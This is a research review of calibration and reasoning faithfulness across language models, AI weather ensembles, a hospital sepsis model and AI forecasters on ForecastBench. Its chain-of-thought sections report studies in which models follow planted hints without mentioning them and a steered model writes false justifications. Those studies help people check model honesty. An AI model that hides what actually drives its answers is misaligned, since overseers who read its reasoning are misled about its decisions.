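In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested language models directly by giving eight of them logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 on compression. After two sets of clues with the same meaning, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. In 2025, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and 10 force values, and asked them to predict the other 440. Most predictions were poor,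 and none of the models' predictions followed Newton's law. The researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise a law they could have stated. All of these models are now old, and the physics test covered only five solar systems.

Other results are more favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for possible rhyme words before it began the second line of a couplet. This is evidence that the model plans over one line, but not that it has a general world model. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict what happens next in text-based environments and found that they could track the environment's state over long interactions. Their robustness depended on how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered, how closely the test conditions matched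 that data, and how complex the environment was.

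## Tests of whether written reasoning reflects what decides the answer

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. To test this, researchers add something to the prompt or remove something from it and check whether the answer changes. If it does, they know what caused the change, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions what they added or removed.

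A model's written reasoning can be faithful even when its answer is wrong, for example if it copies a wrong answer from its prompt and writes that it did so. The reasoning can also be unfaithful when the answer is right, for example if the model copies the answer but claims to have calculated it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relation between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. Reasoning tended to be less faithful where the model was less certain of its answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

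### Hints that models use but do not mention

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and researchers then ask each question again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose. The model switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 10 of those, so the acknowledgement rate is 25%. Some switches would have happened without the hint, because the model's answers are partly random. If it also switches to each of the other options about 4 times, perhaps 4 of the 40 switches had nothing to do with the hint, and the corrected rate is 10 out of 36, or 28%.

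*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes the two best-known experiments. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased prompts towards wrong answers, and the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave hints to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite the same experiment but give a rate below 20%, which may refer to particular types of hint.

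Newer models often have higher rates of mentioning the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. The visible answer did not mention the hint in more than half of these cases, but the hint was missing from both the answer and the reasoning before it in only 11.8%. The measured rate also depends heavily on the method of counting. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model acting as judge classified 69.7% of cases as faithful, compared with 82.6% for a pipeline that relied partly on keywords.

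Anthropic reported in 2025 that some of its newer models hardly used the hints, which left little to measure. A replication with an automated research system from Redwood Research, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, disputes this. It tested six types of hint on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, and every model followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, but it followed the wrong hint on 24% of questions when the hint was a small black square that had marked the chosen option in earlier examples.

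All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points, so their reasoning was less faithful when the hinted answer was right. Part of the gap arises because a model may solve a question on its second attempt without using the hint, and so has no use of it to acknowledge. When the replication excluded questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points, but all 30 models still showed a gap.

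The replication could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the reasoning far more faithful than they had, while the older Claude 3 Opus came close to their figure when judging the same transcripts. The newest GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may have left some mentions out. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model does next, but outsiders see only summaries of that reasoning too, so they cannot check the claim directly.

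Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is not necessarily unfaithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at one option and find a real argument for it. That argument would then be part of what caused the answer, even though the written account is incomplete. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Those answers cannot both be true, so at least one of the arguments for them must be unsound.

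### Confidence inside and outside a forecasting model

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied calibration, activations and written reasoning together. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that the firm Eternis trained with reinforcement learning to predict events. The model receives a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and usually five news articles. It then writes its reasoning, a short answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Its answers were right about 37% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

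The researchers trained a probe on the activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be correct. They tested it on 3,020 attempts at 302 new questions. They also trained probes on two unmodified GLM models and, for mathematics, on two versions of Qwen3-8B, one of which they had trained for calibration. Each table cell gives the probe's result, followed by the result of the best alternative they report.

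| Model and task | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasting | 0.756 / 0.758 | 0.044 / 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | 0.768 / 0.669 | 0.054 / 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | 0.783 / 0.691 | 0.102 / 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 0.894 / 0.752 | 0.083 / 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B trained for calibration, same problems | 0.929 / 0.865 | 0.143 / 0.125 |

For the main model, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. The comparison also favoured the probe, because it was trained on thousands of labelled outcomes, while the researchers used the stated confidence without adjustment. Recalibrating the stated confidence on the same labels might have closed much of the calibration gap. In the mathematics tests, the researchers did recalibrate the alternatives, and the recalibrated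 stated confidence of the model trained for calibration had a lower ECE than the probe.

The GLM results are stronger evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated confidence, because recalibrating that confidence cannot improve its ranking of answers. But GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the reasoning, where the probe could read it. On the 423 attempts without such a draft, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of the stated confidence, a difference not clearly distinguishable from zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, an advantage of 0.110 remained after a similar check.

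The probe's calibration also worsened under distribution shift. On questions based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, the ECE of the main model's probe rose from 0.044 to 0.140, still below the stated confidence's ECE of 0.178.

### Removing and inserting news articles

Sarfati and colleagues tested the same model's faithfulness by removing one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. They averaged the stated probability over three attempts with and without the article, and compared the reasoning texts. Across 1,303 removals, the change in probability correlated only weakly with the change in the text (rank correlation 0.22). The probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the text changed no more than it would between repeated attempts at the same prompt.

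Some of these 107 cases may be due to chance. In 35% of the removals, the stated probability shifted by more than 5 points. If it has a standard deviation of 7 points between attempts at the same prompt, averages of three attempts will differ by that much in over a third of comparisons by chance alone. The measure of textual change is also limited because it compares words and characters, so it can miss a small edit that changes the argument.

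The researchers then inserted a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, into the prompts for 489 questions. On 81.2% of the questions, the model followed the article and cited it in its reasoning. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 2.5%, and mentioned but rejected it on 14.7%. The reasoning was therefore usually faithful, since it showed where the forecast came from. The model would score well on a test of faithfulness alone, even though it usually relied on fabricated evidence.

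Sarfati and colleagues also checked whether a probe for correctness registered these changes. Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 83.6% of cases, and the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57. The directions agreed in 78.5% of the 107 removals where the text had not changed.

They call the probe a lie detector, which claims more than this evidence supports. They trained it to predict correct answers, not to recognise misleading reasoning, and its output does not identify the article responsible. Finding a silent change requires running the model with and without the article, and comparing the stated probabilities from those runs already shows the shift. The probe adds evidence that the internal state changed too. This evidence would be weaker if the stated probability and the probe's output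 came from the same attempts, because random variation between attempts would then change both together.

### The forecast before reasoning

The researchers also measured how much of the forecast exists before any reasoning in Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model from the same family. They made the model answer immediately by giving it an empty block of reasoning, then compared that answer with ten ordinary attempts at each question. On the main test set, the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions, and the confidences stated with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

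A single pass through the network gave a distribution of immediate answers that correlated at 0.98 with the distribution from repeated sampling. The researchers used the spread of the single-pass distribution to decide which questions needed reasoning, which reduced the number of generated tokens by 30–47% without a measurable loss of accuracy.

The answer after reasoning differed from the immediate answer on a third of questions, so the paper's phrase "largely fixed" describes the confidence better than the answer. Some of those differences are probably random, since the smaller model's repeated attempts at a question often disagreed. Reaching an answer early also doesn't make it more likely to be true. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and kept the same wrong answer in 72%.

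### Why mathematics looks different

These results seem to conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, whose base models often could not predict their own answers to mathematics problems without writing out the steps. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. A forecaster can often choose among candidates named in the articles. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles contained the correct answer, and on 26–33% when they did not. In a long calculation, each step depends on the result of the previous one, and a network can compute through only a fixed number of layers before it writes the next token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument, in which all the multi-step work has to happen in the written chain.

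Comparisons between tasks on the same model support this explanation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, interrupted DeepSeek-R1 at many points in its reasoning. Each time, they used a probe to predict its final answer and had another model judge whether the text so far had reached an answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed a choice. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the judge both began near chance and improved at nearly the same rate. This difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

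*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar pattern in five small models by probing the last token before the reasoning. The probes predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 when the task was to spot anachronisms, where reasoning added little accuracy on average. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. The researchers also steered the activations towards the opposite answer. One model then supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This reasoning was false and did not mention the steering that had changed the answer.

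An answer that researchers can decode in advance can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced five models' reasoning on anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers.

Jia and Mu tested whether written reasoning affects the answer by altering one step of a correct chain of thought, removing the steps after it and letting the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They conclude that models do not use their written reasoning on easy tasks but depend on it on hard ones. However, the model could redo the altered step as it continued, so the low figure for GSM8K does not show that it had computed the answer beforehand. The kind of error also mattered more than they suggest. On multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% of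 numerical errors led to a wrong answer, compared with at most 24.2% of verbal ones.

A probe that seems to detect a decision in the middle of the reasoning may instead be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the activations just before the model named a wrong candidate. A probe identified the candidate about to be named 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. The final answer was also undetectable before the reasoning began, although the model went on to solve 98.7% of the puzzles. This again suggests that the model worked out the answer as it wrote.

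The two results differ in more than the kind of task. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models, whereas the forecaster is a larger model trained for its task, and Boppana and colleagues found that answers to MMLU questions could be decoded earlier in larger models. Sarfati and colleagues' mathematics test does not settle the matter, because they read the activations after the reasoning, just before the final answer. The two papers also test for different things. Kadavath and colleagues' models could estimate from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly, which does not require knowing the answer. A model could therefore settle on its confidence before it starts a calculation whose result it cannot yet predict.

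## Records of predictive systems in use: weather, medicine and world events

When a forecasting system is in everyday use, its inputs, its users and the events it predicts may all change at once, so a drop in calibration rarely has one identifiable cause. In an experiment, such as planting a hint in a prompt, the researcher knows what changed. But records of everyday use cover real outcomes and real distribution shifts, including ones that no researcher would have thought to test.

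### Rain forecasts

Of the three fields, weather is the most favourable for calibration, because forecasters make many predictions, learn the outcomes within days and can use them to correct later predictions. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that US forecasters could give reliable probabilities of rain and of daily temperature extremes.

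Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million rain forecasts by the US National Weather Service and two companies. The forecasts covered 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The table compares the Weather Service's average forecast with how often the stations recorded rain or snow.

| Days ahead | Average forecast, October–March | Observed | Average forecast, April–September | Observed |
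|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 21.9% | 17.5% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 21.8% | 15.8% | 21.9% |

The Weather Service underestimated the chance of rain, and the error grew with lead time. Some of this error may be an artefact of the agency's website, which did not show probabilities of 0% and rarely showed 10%. The researchers recorded every missing probability as 0%, so most forecasts of 10% would have been recorded as 0%.

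CustomWeather's forecasts for 14 days ahead gave an average 30.5% chance of precipitation in the cool season, and precipitation fell 30.7% of the time. A match between these averages does not establish calibration. A forecaster who gave the base rate every day would have matched the average as closely.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *TWC Southeast* (2011) reports how often rain followed each forecast probability, using 365,282 forecasts by The Weather Channel for six southeastern states. Over all lead times, rain followed 7% of the forecasts of 0%, 32% of those of 30%, 86% of those of 70% and 95% of those of 100%. The calibration curve, which plots these observed frequencies against the forecast values, was much flatter nine days ahead, when rain followed 14% of the forecasts of 0% and only 40% of those of 60%.

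Bickel and Kim (2008) had already found this problem in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, which covered 14 months of the same company's forecasts at 42 locations. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% or above 90% were not, and longer-term forecasts were less reliable. The company could have used the outcomes to correct its forecasts, so fast feedback leads to calibration only if forecasters use it.

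### Machine-learned ensembles and record heat

Newer weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric motion. Some produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures, and the share of those futures in which an event happens serves as the event's probability.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two probabilistic AI models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022. They compared the models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), both uncorrected and with a statistical correction fitted on 2018 and 2019. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

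| Ensemble | Observed records ÷ forecast records | Records above every member | Brier score for records, compared with ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 1.48 | 39–45% | – |
| ECMWF, corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% | 14% better |
| WeatherGen | about 0.95 | 11–21% | 21% better |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% | 24% better |

The ratios and Brier scores are for forecasts three days ahead, and the middle column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days. There were 148 records for every 100 that ECMWF's probabilities implied. The correction overshot, probably because it assumes a bell curve whose upper tail is too heavy for extreme heat. Both AI models were close to calibrated on average.

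The AI ensembles' advantage over ECMWF's was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where about half of the records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF. The main results use ECMWF's own estimate of the weather as the truth. That estimate contains 795,818 record cases and another reconstruction, ERA5, contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. When scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles did worse than ECMWF's on records at some hours of the day.

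A threshold based on data up to 2017 may also fall within the range of a model's training data if the model was trained on later years. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the record* that the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 in a public archive came from a version trained on data through 2021. They defined records over 1979–2021 instead, and tested four AI ensembles two to ten days ahead. Scored against ERA5, all four beat ECMWF on heat and cold records at every lead time, but results for wind were mixed.

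For heat, the advantage grew as the researchers moved the threshold further beyond the old record, but better scores did not mean the forecasts were calibrated. One threshold was two standard deviations above the record, where the standard deviation measures how much the month's maximum varies from year to year. Two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble predicted about eight times as many cases above this threshold as occurred. Two AI models predicted more than twice as many as occurred, and the other two predicted about a third too few. These ratios are based on 28 observed cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

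ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few records in one study and too many extreme ones in the other. The second study used a coarser grid, more extreme thresholds and ERA5 as the truth, and any of these may explain the difference. Van Velthoven and colleagues also warn that a local record may resemble conditions from elsewhere in a model's global training data. An unprecedented temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so these tests do not show that the models can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data.

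Both teams dispute an earlier assessment by Zhang and colleagues, who found that AI models underestimated records, and by more when the record was broken by a wider margin. Those models gave a single forecast rather than an ensemble. If tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38 °C. If the record is 40 °C, 16% of such days break it, and the temperature on those days averages about 41 °C, so even an ideal forecast appears about 3 °C too low. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based and AI models contain similar information about extremes, and that their rankings differ between scores mainly because each score penalises different kinds of miscalibration.

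Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that leading models were miscalibrated for extreme wind speeds. Changing the training loss improved calibration for these extremes but worsened it for ordinary winds.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Some of the best-documented failures of predictive models under distribution shift are in medicine. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

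In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning a test on patients from outside the developer's data. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the 38,455 hospital stays they studied from 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations at different hospitals.

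Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, but hospitals train the second on their own past patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

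| Health system | AUROC | Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The sepsis model scores patients from 0 to 100. Emory flagged patients who scored 37 or higher. If the scores were percentages, at least 37% of those patients should have developed sepsis, but only 25% did. At Michigan, the threshold and the percentage of flagged patients who developed sepsis were almost equal. A hospital therefore cannot use another's threshold, even though each trained the model on its own patients. With Emory's threshold, the model would detect fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

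The results also leave out some of the patients who fell ill fastest. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored first-hour scores when no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

### Calibration drift between hospitals and over time

When a model is used at a new hospital, its ability to rank patients often holds up better than its calibration. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of heart complications in Kawasaki disease, uses the term "calibration drift" for calibration that worsens over time. Medical researchers usually measure miscalibration by fitting Platt scaling to the new patients' outcomes. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean the forecasts need no correction.

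*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) reports an AUROC near 0.90 for a thyroid cancer model at a second site, but a calibration slope of 0.304. If the intercept were zero, a slope that low would mean that about 66% of patients given a 90% forecast had the predicted outcome. Overall, about 61 bad outcomes occurred for every 100 the model predicted.

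*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after surgery on the aorta. The model was almost perfectly calibrated at the original hospital but underestimated the risk at another. Its calibration intercept there was 1.633, which means the actual odds of a long stay were about five times the predicted odds. A forecast of 20% would then correspond to a real risk of about 56%. The researchers suspect differences in care, referral and discharge policy, which a patient's own data would not fully reveal.

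A simple adjustment may sometimes be enough. In the Kawasaki study, the complication occurred in 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in the other, and the researchers corrected only the intercept. That correction suits pure label shift, but it cannot fix a slope of 0.304.

There is less evidence about how calibration drifts over the years. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, concludes that calibration commonly deteriorates over 12 to 36 months, but few of the studies it covers followed a model for more than a year. One that did found stable calibration slopes over about three years. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a 2026 review of models for people with type 2 diabetes, found frequent miscalibration. It cites new treatments as one reason older models lose accuracy, since a formula fitted before statins became common will overstate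 the risk of patients who take them.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of sepsis can change the outcome, because a doctor may respond by treating the patient. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis without early treatment, and its alerts lead to early treatment that prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients then develop sepsis, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will learn that such patients have a 20% risk, and it may stop raising the alerts that led to their early treatment.

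Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ failure. When a doctor responds to an alert by ordering the culture and the antibiotics, the patient meets part of this definition because of the alert. A similar patient without an alert might never be recorded as a case.

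Only the new version of Epic's model was raising alerts, which could have biased the comparison between the two versions. The comparison favoured the new version if the alerts led doctors to record more cases, and the old one if they prevented cases. Wong and colleagues report that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years at every site, so the net effect on the number of cases was probably small, although the two effects could have cancelled each other out. When they measured performance only up to the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, the new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

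If a model runs silently before launch, nobody can act on its forecasts, so researchers can compare them with outcomes they did not affect. Randomly withholding some alerts would allow this comparison to continue after launch, but it raises an ethical question if the alerts help.

### Language models against superforecasters

Forecasts of world events cover elections, prices, wars and court cases. The main test of language models on such questions is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions cover only events still undecided when a system submits its forecasts. Half the overall score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from questions generated automatically from data series such as share prices. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

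By October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute now reports a Brier Index,

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\,\bigl(1 - \sqrt{B}\bigr),$$

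where B is the Brier score after an adjustment for how hard the questions were. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50. Without any adjustment, the two scores above would correspond to about 71.5 and 68.2.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, which means that equally good forecasters would often differ by that much by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, and the institute claims only that parity is likely.

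The comparison has weaker data on the superforecasters than on the current systems. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions, so the comparison relies on the adjustment for difficulty. *The copier line*, an independent analysis of the data from August 2026, counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, and these carry as much weight as their 521 questions from data series. By contrast, the 572 entries in the published data average about 740 resolved market forecasts each.

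Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers submit new systems every two weeks, so one may pass the human benchmark by luck. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

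A system may also score well on market questions largely by repeating the current market price. It would then be about as well calibrated as the traders without making a forecast of its own. Vaticinus Research, a forecasting company, argues in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) that this describes most language models. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, it found that the models added almost no information to the price, whereas superforecasters clearly added some in the one round with public human data. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and predates the July results, so it does not settle whether the same is true of the newest systems.

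### The Metaculus Cup

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus launched a benchmark called FutureEval and reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of every AI system (Metaculus, 2026). It projected that AI would overtake the platform's wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

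The win is good evidence of skill but weak evidence of calibration. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. This rewards early forecasts and frequent updates, which helps a bot that can check the news at any hour. The best human forecasters may not have entered, and the questions ran for at most four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, calls such results exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests and notes that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident.

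Skill on these questions may not extend to conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that tests about a year earlier had found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that newer results were not yet available.

### Leakage in tests on past events

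To avoid waiting months for results, developers also test their systems on past events. These backtests are misleading if information about the outcome reaches the system, a problem researchers call leakage. The training text may include reports of the event, or a search may return a page that someone edited after the event.

Suppose a backtest has 100 questions and the model's training text contains the answers to 20 of them. If the model's Brier score is close to 0 on those 20 and 0.20 on the other 80, its overall score is about 0.16. Leakage has then improved the score by about 0.04, twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. Leakage can also hide overconfidence. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to each of 50 answers, 20 of which were leaked. If it gets all 20 of those right and 21 of the other 30, it is correct 82% of the time in the backtest but would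 be correct only 70% of the time on new questions of the same kind.

Even without leaked facts, repeated testing on past questions is a problem. An AI forecasting company can rerun its system on the same questions, changing the instructions each time. The instructions that score best will do so partly because they suit those particular questions. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid both problems by asking about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows.

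Backtests are safer for weather models than for models trained on web text, which cannot be divided as cleanly by date. Van Velthoven and colleagues generated most of their 2022 forecasts years later, but each measurement in their training data has a date, so they could confirm that training stopped before the test year.

### How many questions a calibration curve needs

Questions about the future avoid leakage but resolve slowly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, over 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a good deal of random noise would beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time.

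Measuring calibration takes even more data than producing a ranking, because the forecasts have to be divided among several bins. If a forecaster gives ten events a probability of 80% but such events happen only 70% of the time, there is still a 38% chance that eight or more of the ten will happen. Reducing the standard error of the observed frequency to 2 percentage points takes 400 independent questions forecast at 80%. If the superforecasters' 57 market questions were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold fewer than six.

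Calibration is harder to judge when the questions are about related events. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten election results that all depend on the same polling error. In the extreme case, either all ten happen or none does, so the observed frequency is 100% or 0%, however good the forecast was. More generally, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) state in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who don't get feedback after each event, as Dawid's theorem assumes they do, should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

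### Feedback, stability and data

| | Weather | Medicine | World events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | Hours to two weeks | Hours for sepsis, years for heart disease | Days to years |
| Stability of the process | The physics is constant, while the climate changes slowly | Patients, treatments and policies differ between hospitals and change over time | Many events are one-off |
| Amount of data | Millions of rain forecasts | 7,401 sepsis cases in four health systems | Dozens to hundreds of resolved questions per forecaster |
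| Effect of the forecast on the outcome | None | Can be large | Usually small |

Hospitals learn whether a patient has sepsis within hours or days, about as fast as a forecaster learns whether it rained, so speed of feedback alone does not explain the differences. The first Epic model had fixed coefficients, so its forecasts could not improve as outcomes came in, and those outcomes also depended on what doctors did.

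The calibration of AI systems that forecast world events is also hard to check because developers replace the systems so often. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, and by the time its forecasts for the following year resolve, its developer will probably have released a successor. A developer can still correct a system's average overconfidence with little effort, as Wu and colleagues did on factual questions. Checking whether the correction also holds for wars, elections or market crashes would take many resolved questions of each kind, and such events are rare.
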